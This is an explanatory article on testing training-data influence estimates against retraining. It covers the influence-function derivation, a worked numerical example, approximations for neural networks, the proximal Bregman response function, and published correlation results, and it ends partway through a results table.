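# Checking training-data influence estimates against retraining

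## What an influence score claims and how retraining would test it

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a given behaviour of a machine learning model. Attribution methods give every training example a number, called its influence score, for that behaviour. Developers use the scores to find the data behind a faulty output and to choose data for removal, and some researchers propose paying data owners according to them. The most direct way to check these estimates is to change the training data, train the model again and compare the measured change in behaviour with the predicted one. Retraining is expensive, and for the largest language models it is infeasible.

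### Training, and the model that nobody trained

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A small classifier has a few thousand of them and a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the parameters to get a low average loss over the training data. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a classifier, it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Neural networks are trained in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss on a few examples. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The program then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction opposite the gradient.

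Attribution starts from a query, the test input or behaviour whose dependence on the training data is in question. It might be a photograph that a classifier got wrong, or a sentence that a language model completed. The model's behaviour on the query is measured by a readout, a number such as its loss on the query or the log-odds it gives the correct class. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the leave-one-out score of a training example as the readout of a model trained without the example minus that of the model trained on everything. If the readout is the loss and the difference is positive, removing the example raised the loss on the query, so the example had been helping.

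An influence score predicts that difference without the second training run. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) frames the question as what would happen to the model's prediction on one test input if one training sample were missing. It adds that omitting one sample out of millions or billions hardly changes the model's overall behaviour, but that some samples matter much more than others for a particular input.

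Checking whether the highest-scored examples look relevant cannot replace retraining the model without them. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) consider such inspection a useful sanity check but subjective and unreliable, because two images can look alike even when one has little effect on how the model treats the other.

### The influence function

The formula behind many attribution methods comes from robust statistics, the study of how far estimates depend on individual data points. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, trace it to work by Hampel in 1974. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. For a training set of n examples, the predicted change in the query's loss on removal of one example is

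(1/n) × (query gradient) × (inverse Hessian) × (example gradient)

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their trained values.

The derivation changes the example's weight slightly and calculates how the minimum of the training loss moves. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Giving one example a small extra weight ε adds ε times its gradient to that sum, so the parameters have to shift until the curvature of the training loss produces an equal and opposite gradient. The shift is −ε × (inverse Hessian) × (example gradient). Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n, which makes the shift (1/n) × (inverse Hessian) × (example gradient). Multiplying this shift by the query gradient gives the change in the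 query's loss. Koh and Liang's score is the effect of adding weight, so it has the opposite sign and lacks the factor 1/n.

The example gradient measures how strongly the example was still changing the parameters when training ended. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a zero gradient and therefore a score of zero, regardless of what it contributed earlier in training. The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. Removing an example moves a parameter further when fewer other examples constrain it. The query gradient picks out the parameter changes that affect the query.

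Koh and Liang used a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s to show how the Hessian affects influence scores. When they left it out of the formula, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, and every image with the other label appeared harmful. When they included it, many of the images that appeared harmful had the same label as the test image.

All of this presumes that training has reached a single, well-defined minimum, which is seldom true of neural networks.

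### Five numbers worked in full

The prediction and the check can both be done by hand for a very small model. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, and the model has one parameter, its guess at a typical value. The training loss on each number is half the squared difference between the guess and the number. The guess with the lowest average loss is the mean, 8. The query loss is the squared difference between the guess and 5, so for the trained model it is (8 − 5)² = 9.

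There are five examples, so 1/n in the formula is 1/5. The query gradient is 2 × (8 − 5) = 6. The Hessian of the average training loss is 1, and so is its inverse. The gradient for each example is 8 minus its number. The predicted change from removing a number is therefore 6/5 × (8 − number). Retraining means taking the mean of the four remaining numbers.

| Number removed | Example gradient | Predicted change in query loss | Mean after retraining | Query loss after retraining | Measured change |
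|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6 | +7.2 | 9.5 | 20.25 | +11.25 |
| 4 | +4 | +4.8 | 9 | 16 | +7 |
| 6 | +2 | +2.4 | 8.5 | 12.25 | +3.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | −12 | −14.4 | 5 | 0 | −9 |

The formula ranks the five numbers correctly from most helpful to most harmful, and every sign is correct. The sizes of the estimated effects are wrong for every number except 8. The formula understates the benefit of 2, 4 and 6 by between a quarter and just over a third, and overstates the harm of 20 by 60 per cent.

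Part of the error comes from how the formula estimates the shift in the mean. Removing a number shifts the mean by a quarter of (8 − number), because four numbers remain, but the formula uses a fifth. The rest comes from treating the query loss as a straight line with slope 6 when it is a parabola. For the number 20, the formula subtracts 14.4 from a loss of 9 and gives −5.4, which is impossible because a squared difference can't be negative. Both errors shrink as the data set grows. With 50,000 numbers, the difference between dividing by 50,000 and by 49,999 is negligible, and removing one number usually moves the mean so little that the straight line fits well.

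### Sign, order and size

Whether the scores in the table are correct depends on what someone wants from them. They have the right sign if they separate helpful examples from harmful ones, the right order if they rank the examples as retraining would, and the right size if the predicted changes match the measured ones. These scores have the right order, but their sizes are badly wrong.

The formula ranks the numbers in the same order as retraining when they are sorted from most positive to most negative influence. But a user who asks which single number matters most, in either direction, will compare absolute values, and there the two methods disagree. The formula gives 14.4 for the number 20 and 7.2 for the number 2, so 20 ranks first, while retraining gives 9 for 20 and 11.25 for 2, so 2 ranks first.

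Most published checks report a correlation between predicted and measured changes. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line. Each value is first converted to its deviation from its list's average. The correlation is the sum of the products of paired deviations, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. In the example this gives 252 / √(288 × 235.875), or about 0.97. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation with each value replaced by its rank within its list. The ranks in the example agree exactly, so the result is 1. Both measures range from −1 to 1, with values near 0 when the measured changes show no overall tendency to rise or fall as the predictions rise.

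Neither correlation tests whether the predictions are the right size. Both would stay the same if every prediction in the table were ten times larger. They don't guarantee that the signs are right either. Subtracting 10 from every prediction would make all five examples look harmful without changing either correlation. Testing size requires measuring the errors directly, for example with the mean squared error. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) counts attribution scores as accurate when the mean squared error of their predictions is low. In the five-number example, the average absolute error is 2.5, compared with a query loss of 9.

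On real models the two correlations are often similar. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 and compared predictions with the results of 400 retrained models. In *Bergson*, the paper describing their open-source attribution library, they report a Spearman correlation of 0.26 and a Pearson correlation of 0.30 for one widely used form of influence function.

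Different uses of attribution can tolerate different errors. For data removal, the sign of the score matters most, because a wrong sign leads a developer to delete data that was helping. In the example, deleting 20 is the right decision, even though the model would improve much less than forecast. Quirke and colleagues recommend the most exact and most compute-intensive class of method for ambitious filtering of safety-relevant data, such as material that teaches a model about biological weapons, because such filtering needs very high accuracy.

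Debugging can tolerate larger errors in influence scores. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the data so that three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient, and only the child who had not returned helped the model towards the correct prediction. With a gap that wide, a score could be off by a factor of two or three and still lead to the fault. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed it, because 14 of the 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child.

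*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* describes a scheme that pays data suppliers in proportion to their data's influence on a model's outputs, so payment depends on the size of the scores. If the owners of 2, 4 and 6 shared a fund in proportion to their predicted benefit, they would get 50, 33 and 17 per cent. Retraining would give them 52, 33 and 15 per cent. The predicted shares are closer to the retraining results than the raw scores are, because an error common to all the scores cancels out in a proportion. A scheme that also charged the owner of 20 for the harm would overcharge by 60 per cent, because the error would not cancel out.

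### Methods for neural networks

The Hessian is the obstacle to using the formula on a neural network. It has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so even a model with 7,840 parameters has a Hessian with about 61 million entries. For a model with billions of parameters, nobody can store the matrix, let alone invert it. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

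EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the influence function but replaces its Hessian with a product of much smaller matrices for each layer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) consider this family of approximations the most faithful, in theory, of those they compare for large language models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, which compresses the gradients, corrects them for curvature and scales each to the same length. The method needs little enough computation to run on a corpus of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). TRAK, from Park and colleagues, treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. It compresses those gradients by random projection, applies a leave-one-out formula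 from logistic regression and averages over several trained models.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes TracIn, which uses a few checkpoints, or copies of the parameters saved during training. At each checkpoint, TracIn multiplies the example gradient by the query gradient and weights the product by the size of the training step. It then adds up the results. It uses no Hessian.

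The remaining two methods follow the training run. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every training step to compute the exact derivative of the readout with respect to each training example's weight. SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues, approximates the same calculation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating gradients and curvature as steady within each. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints. Both methods need checkpoints from the training run, so if a model is released only in its final form, they can be applied to later fine-tuning but not to the original training.

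Some of these scores are not on the scale of a change in loss. TrackStar gives every gradient the same length, so its scores are cosine similarities between −1 and 1. Retraining can test their order but not their size. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted losses against true losses, they left MAGIC's predictions unchanged but rescaled those of the two other methods to match the spread of the true losses.

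TracIn also measures something somewhat different, namely how much the query's loss fell at the moments when training used a given example. Pruthi and colleagues point out that if the training set contains two copies of an image, deleting one is likely to change nothing, even though the pair may matter a great deal. TracIn would then give each copy a substantial score, while leave-one-out retraining would give each a score near zero, and both calculations would be correct.

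### What the check costs

Statisticians first studied the effect of deleting observations in models where checking it takes almost no extra computation. Koh and Liang trace influence diagnostics to work by Cook and others in the 1970s and 1980s, beginning with Cook's 1977 paper. In a linear regression fitted by least squares, the exact effect of leaving out any one observation can be calculated from the original fit. The correction to the influence estimate depends on the observation's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at a point depends on the observation there. For the mean of five numbers, every leverage is 1/5. The influence function gives a shift of −2.4 in the mean when 20 is removed, and dividing by 1 − 1/5 gives −3, the shift that retraining produced. The data sets were also small, and one 1980 study had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

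There is no such shortcut for neural networks, so a full check takes one training run for each example. For one of their tests, Koh and Liang used a collection of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, so checking every score would take 55,000 runs. They retrained for the 500 images with the largest predicted effects. Each retrained model can be reused for every query, since measuring another readout takes very little compute. With the influence function, the step that takes the most compute is multiplying the query gradient by the inverse Hessian. This happens once per query, and the result can be reused for all the training examples.

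Training is partly random, which multiplies the number of runs again. Changing the seed, the number that fixes choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data, can change the readout even when the data stay the same. Evaluators therefore repeat each retraining with several seeds and average the results. With five seeds, the 55,000 runs become 275,000. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) identifies this repetition as a main source of the computation required, since it applies to every altered training set.

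Evaluators reduce the number of retraining runs by removing many examples at a time and checking the predicted combined effect. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training data, and Bae and colleagues trained up to 100 on each of 100 subsets. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) published their trained models in *dattri*, a software library for attribution, so that other researchers would not have to repeat the hundreds or thousands of runs that some tests require.

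None of these savings makes retraining tests practical for the pretraining of a large language model, the long first stage of training on general text. Chang and colleagues used a corpus of 365 million passages for their 8-billion-parameter model. They rule out tests by removal and retraining at that scale because pretraining even once is expensive.

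## Why a sound estimate and a retrained model can disagree

Retraining can give a different result from an influence function even when both calculations are correct. The influence formula relies on conditions that a simple statistical model can meet but a neural network does not. It still produces a number for a neural network, but that number may describe something other than the effect of deleting an example and retraining.

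### Conditions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes a strictly convex training loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training must reach that point, because the derivation relies on all the examples' gradients summing to zero there. The Hessian must be invertible, and the change to the data must be small enough that the minimum moves in almost a straight line.

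Logistic regression meets these conditions well if its training loss includes a penalty on large weights. Neural networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the starting weights help determine which set training finds. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The gradients then don't cancel, and the weights would keep moving if training continued, even on the same data.

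Inverting the Hessian also introduces error, because it amounts to dividing by the curvature of the loss in each direction. In a neural network most of these curvatures are close to zero, so small errors in them cause large errors in the score. Some are negative, so the loss curves downward in those directions and the formula moves the weights the wrong way. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a curvature of about −5 in an image classifier whose regularisation was about 0.0001, far too weak to cancel it.

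Practitioners repair the formula in two ways. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights and has no negative curvature for the usual losses. They also add a positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so that no division is by zero. The predicted change in the query's loss becomes

(1/n) × (query gradient) × (G + λI)⁻¹ × (example gradient)

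where I is the identity matrix. Anyone can evaluate this expression for any network at any point in training, apart from the cost of the inverse. But the argument about a minimum that shifts when an example disappears no longer justifies it.

### From retraining to the formula in five steps

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) worked out what the repaired formula actually estimates. They started from leave-one-out retraining and changed the procedure one step at a time until it matched the formula. The five changes are a warm start, proximity to the trained weights, an allowance for unfinished training, linearisation and an approximate solver.

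Retraining normally begins from the original starting weights, but the influence function describes small movements around the trained weights. The corresponding retraining would therefore delete the example and continue from the trained weights, which is called a warm start. The two kinds of retraining end at the same minimum in a strictly convex problem, but often don't in a neural network.

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows why a sound estimate and a retrained model can disagree. Suppose the model fits one training example when a = 1 and another when a + b = 3. Training from a = b = 0 ends at a = 1, b = 2, where both examples fit perfectly. If the second example is deleted and training continues from there (a warm start), neither parameter changes, because the remaining example still fits. If training instead restarts from zero without the second example, a goes to 1 and b stays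 at 0. The influence function gives the second example a score of zero for every query, which agrees with the warm start, even though b moved from 0 to 2 only because of that example.

**Proximity.** Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖² to the training loss, where θ is the new weights and θˢ the trained ones. The damped formula therefore estimates how the weights respond to the deletion while staying close to their trained values. Bae and colleagues compare this to continuing training for only a limited number of steps.

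**Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, continuing it without an example mixes two effects, the loss of the example and the extra training. Suppose a model is learning to guess the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, which is 8, and training stopped when its guess was 7. If we delete the number 8 and continue training, the guess rises to 8, the mean of the other four numbers. It would also have risen to 8 with all five numbers, so the whole rise comes from finishing the training.

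Bae and colleagues remove the effect of extra training by replacing the training loss with a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the trained model's outputs. The trained weights minimize this measure by definition, no matter how early training stopped, so any change in the optimal weights comes only from deleting the example.

**Linearisation.** The formula follows a straight line from the trained weights, but the true response may curve. In the worked example, this was the difference between dividing by five and dividing by four.

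Bae and colleagues approximated the inverse with LiSSA, an algorithm that approaches the answer through thousands of small corrections. Stopping it early leaves an error in the estimate.

### The proximal Bregman response function

After the first three steps, the procedure defines the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Its value is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/n) × Σᵢ D(yᵢ, yᵢˢ) − ε × L(θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

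Here yᵢ is the network's output on training example i with the new weights and yᵢˢ its output with the trained weights. L(θ) is the loss on the example whose removal is in question, and setting ε to 1/n removes it. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far an output has moved:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − L′(yˢ) × (y − yˢ)

L(y) is now the training loss as a function of the output, and L′ is its gradient. The divergence is the loss minus its linear approximation around the old output. For a loss of half the squared error, the divergence is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs.

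The PBRF has three terms. The first, made up of divergences, keeps the network's outputs on the training data close to what they were. The second pushes the network to do worse on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights near their trained values.

With the guess stopped at 7 and no damping, removing the number 8 means minimising ½(θ − 7)² − (1/5) × ½(θ − 8)², which has its minimum at 6.75. The guess falls because the 8 had been pulling it upward. The influence function predicts 6.8, and the difference of 0.05 is linearisation error. Continued training moved the guess up instead.

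The link between the Gauss–Newton version of the formula and the PBRF follows algebraically. *Steering by Influence* (2026), on using influence scores to steer language models, describes the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF. It is exact for the rate of change under a tiny reweighting, but estimating the effect of removing an example completely still involves linearisation error.

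### How large the five differences are

Bae and colleagues measured each difference on models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The run from scratch used the original starting weights and, at first, the same data order, but lasted 50% longer than the original training. The other versions started from the trained weights and ran for half the original number of passes through the data. The researchers then measured the average distance between successive versions' outputs on the training set.

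The table gives a selection of the distances. Their scale depends on the network, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Unfinished training | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnoses | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST (clothing images) | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
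| Autoencoder, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank (English text) | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In most of the networks, the warm start, proximity and unfinished training account for nearly all of the discrepancy. Bae and colleagues call these three differences "gaps" because they are differences between the answers to different questions, and use "error" only for linearisation and the solver. The transformer has the largest errors in the table. Its proximity gap is about six times its linearisation error, compared with several thousand times in the image networks.

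Removing more data sharply increases the linearisation error and also widens the warm-start gap. Wider networks have less linearisation error, and longer training narrows the gap from stopping early. A stronger penalty on large weights reduces all five differences. More damping makes the solver and the linearisation more accurate but moves the target further from ordinary retraining.

### Agreement with the PBRF and with retraining

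The researchers also compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes each procedure produced. They trained five networks on a tenth of the MNIST digits. Each cell below gives the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation with the influence estimates.

| Procedure | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
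| Continuing from trained weights | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

The estimates follow the PBRF closely but show no consistent relation to retraining from scratch. The individual retraining correlations are weak evidence. If each rests on 20 deletions, values up to about 0.44 in either direction would be unsurprising even with no relation. The paper also reports two different values for the multilayer perceptron, −0.55 in the main text and −0.10 in the appendix. For LeNet, the estimates have a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the PBRF but a Spearman correlation of 0.52, so a high Pearson correlation doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

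Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF as the quantity that the formula approximates, so high correlations with it are not very surprising. The experiment adds evidence that linearisation and the solver introduce little error when one example is removed from an image classifier or a small regression network. The paper reports no such correlations for the transformer.

A further experiment suggests that the extra training causes much of the mismatch between influence estimates and ordinary retraining. The researchers continued training twice from the trained weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and compared the estimates with the difference between the two results. The Pearson correlation was 0.73 on MNIST, up from 0.21 with a single continued run, and 0.69 on FashionMNIST, up from 0.05. For the PBRF, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.91. Because both runs started from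 the trained weights, they do not show whether the estimates would match a model trained from scratch.

### Testing EK-FAC against the same target

The PBRF gives developers of faster approximations a definite target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used the PBRF to check EK-FAC before applying it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. LiSSA was too slow for models of that size because it takes many steps, each requiring at least as much work as computing a gradient.

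EK-FAC treats the layers of a network as independent. For each layer, it starts from two small matrices, one describing the signals entering the layer and the other the gradients at its output. Their Kronecker product approximates the layer's block of the Gauss–Newton Hessian. EK-FAC keeps the principal directions of this approximation but recomputes the curvature along each one. Damping then only requires adding λ to each curvature. EK-FAC replaces the solver in the decomposition and doesn't change the other four differences.

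EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA when judged against the PBRF, and its inverse calculation was orders of magnitude faster. This result supports using EK-FAC in place of the slower LiSSA. But Grosse and colleagues say they did not examine how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena that interest them. Because the PBRF stays close to the trained weights, they expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a network during training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together).

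### Predictions that fade as training continues

Schioppa and colleagues studied the mismatch by examining the training run itself. They found that some of the textbook conditions, such as convexity, matter less than they seem to. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), a slightly reweighted loss has its own stationary point nearby, even when the loss isn't convex. The influence function gives the direction towards this new point, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach it.

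The more serious problem is that small differences compound. When one example has slightly less weight, the two models' parameters differ after one step. Their later gradients then differ both because the example is weighted differently and because the parameters have changed, and this continues throughout training. TracIn leaves out the effect of the changed parameters because it adds up the contributions of separate steps as though an early change had no effect on later gradients. MAGIC includes this effect by computing the exact derivative through the training run.

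For training by gradient descent, the researchers proved a limit on how far the two sets of weights can drift apart:

distance ≤ C × ε × S × (1 + e^(2AS))

S is the sum of the step sizes so far, and ε is the change in the example's weight. C limits how strongly that change affects the gradients, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary as the weights move. The distance need not grow exponentially just because its limit does, so the researchers measured it. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training two models: the language model BERT on a sentence-classification task, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In both, the distance grew exponentially with S, at a faster rate at first and a slower one later.

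In a second experiment, the researchers tested the scores by starting from a saved checkpoint, reducing the weight of one training example at a time, and continuing training with the same data order and random choices. They repeated this for 32 training examples and measured the loss on 16 test examples at each step, which gave 512 changes in loss to compare with the scores from the checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and declined more slowly. The correlation also faded in T5 (another language model) and in a vision transformer.

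The random choices were fixed, so noise between runs can't explain the decline. The results did depend on the solver, however. The Hessian-based scores showed no predictive power at any step with conjugate gradients, a standard method for the inverse calculation, because it requires positive curvature in every direction. A related method without that requirement restored the early correlation. A researcher who had tried only the usual solver could have mistaken a numerical failure for a failure of the influence function.

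The near-zero linearisation errors that Bae and colleagues measured seem to contradict this result, but the two experiments differed in how freely the network could move. The PBRF penalises any departure from the trained weights and outputs, which keeps the response within the range where a linear approximation works. Schioppa and colleagues continued ordinary training without such a penalty. They also object that Bae and colleagues' analysis depends on convexity, although the two accounts agree where that condition holds.

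### Which answer counts as correct

The leave-one-out score is defined by retraining, so retraining is the standard, and most of the correlations for neural networks fail it. Basu, Pope and Feizi concluded this from their own experiments in 2020 and called influence functions in deep learning fragile.

Bae and colleagues reply that influence functions accurately estimate something different, namely how the existing model would respond locally. They argue that the effect of extra training is a nuisance, that influence functions may be more useful than retraining in this respect, and that many applications do not need exact retraining results. When they randomly relabelled a tenth of the training examples in their MNIST subset, inspecting the fifth of the data with the highest PBRF scores uncovered over 80 per cent of the mislabelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey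 of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

Schioppa and colleagues consider it incorrect to evaluate influence functions by retraining from scratch. They propose testing and using the scores over a limited number of fine-tuning steps instead. To correct a wrong prediction, they retrieved the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the desired one and trained on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked far more often than the same procedure with random examples that carried the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2 per cent on average.

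The title of a LessWrong post, *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, raises the question of how influence functions are then supposed to help. A local estimate is relevant to someone who wants to repair an existing model with a few more training steps, but a developer who deletes data and trains a new model needs to know the effect of retraining. Even if the mismatch between the two is called a gap instead of an error, the local estimate can still mispredict how the new model behaves.

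In the two-parameter model, the only example responsible for moving b away from zero gets a score of zero, so a developer who wanted b to return to zero would leave that example in the data. The PBRF also gives it a score of zero. The same could happen with dangerous text that a language model has learned perfectly, because such text no longer produces a gradient.

The PBRF can also differ from retraining even when the training conditions match. Suppose two models start from a guess of 0 and train for equally long, one on all five numbers and the other without the number 8. Both data sets have a mean of 8, so the two guesses stay equal and are both 7 when training stops early. Deleting the 8 therefore has no effect, whereas under the PBRF the guess falls to 6.75.

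Retraining is not a fixed standard either. Because its result varies with the seed, some researchers define attribution over many runs.

Researchers can interpret influence scores locally and still test their conclusions by retraining. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for sentences that teach a language model a grammatical pattern without containing it. They interpret their EK-FAC scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it. Their models had about 67 million parameters and were trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 patterns, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 highest-scored of the rest, and retrained from the same starting weights with the same data order.

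Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern's test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns in each of five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points and a range of 3.2 to 44.4. Removing the sentences selected for a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method had not just found sentences that help with grammar in general. The local scores evidently carried information about the effects of retraining. However, the experiment used them to select a large group, which they can do well even if many individual scores are wrong.

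### When removing an example changes the later data

So far we have assumed that removing one example leaves the rest of the training data unchanged, but some systems collect their own data as they learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour, which changes what it tries next. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, shows that "training again without this example" then has two meanings. In a replay, the altered learner trains on the data that the original learner recorded. In an intervention, the altered learner collects new data through its own actions after the change.

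Rege uses a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms. Suppose arm 1 always pays a reward, arm 0 never does, and the learner starts with an equal chance of choosing either arm. If it chooses arm 1 in the first round, Rege's update rule with a step size of 0.5 raises its probability of choosing arm 1 to 73 per cent. Choosing arm 1 again in the second round raises that probability to 84 per cent.

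If the learner makes no update after the first round, a replay still gives it the recorded reward from arm 1 in the second round. It finishes at 73 per cent, so the first update was worth 11 percentage points. In an intervention, the learner chooses again in the second round, with only an even chance of picking arm 1. Its final probability averages 62 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the original learner when its second round can also vary. By this measure the first update was worth 20 points, because it also made the second reward more likely.

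Another of Rege's examples shows that the two measures can even have opposite signs. Rege also proves that the effect of an intervention can't always be calculated from replays, even given the result of replaying every possible sequence of later data and the probability of each sequence under the original learner. The calculation also requires knowing how the intervention changes those probabilities. It is possible if the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, the rule for choosing them is known, and the original learner had some chance of taking every action that the altered one might take. Otherwise, retraining on a stored log measures only the replay effect, and a direct check of the intervention requires letting the altered learner collect its data again many times.

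## Removing one training example and retraining

Leave-one-out tests require a training run for each removed example, so researchers check between a few dozen and a few hundred examples. They have to choose which examples to remove, how to retrain and which query to measure, and published conclusions about influence functions depend heavily on these choices.

### Agreement in small models

Koh and Liang first tested a model that meets the formula's conditions, a logistic regression that sorts MNIST digits into ten classes. For one test image that the model misclassified, they took the 500 training images with the largest positive or negative scores and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and measured changes matched closely on their plot, but they did not report a correlation coefficient. A faster solver that sampled the training data at random was also accurate, and a single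 run of it was noisier but still found the most influential images.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also reports a test on a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image. The network had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps without reaching a minimum. Because the Hessian had negative curvature, the influence estimates used damping of 0.01. Each of the 100 most influential training images was removed in turn, and training continued from the trained weights for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between predicted and measured changes in test loss was 0.86.

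Koh and Liang's third model was a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line for the others. The second derivative of a straight line is zero, so the Hessian does not reflect how close an example is to the corner where the two parts meet. The formula greatly overestimated the effects of removal. They then replaced the corner with a smooth curve when calculating the scores, without changing the trained model. Across 100 removals, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.95.

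### Deeper and wider networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) asked whether the agreement would hold in other networks. They started with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers from three species, because the networks trained on it are small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, removed training examples from the top sixth and continued from the trained weights for 7,500 steps. They used the test flower with the highest loss as the query.

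For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and networks with eight layers also did considerably worse than shallow ones. Basu and colleagues attribute part of the decline to curvature, which rose as they added layers. A linear approximation can become inaccurate over a shorter distance when the loss has more curvature.

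They then tested standard image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they removed the 40 highest-scored training images one at a time, then continued training for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. The table lists the networks roughly from the smallest and shallowest to the deepest, giving the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation for the test image with the highest loss.

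| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
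| ResNet-18 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.32 / 0.14 |

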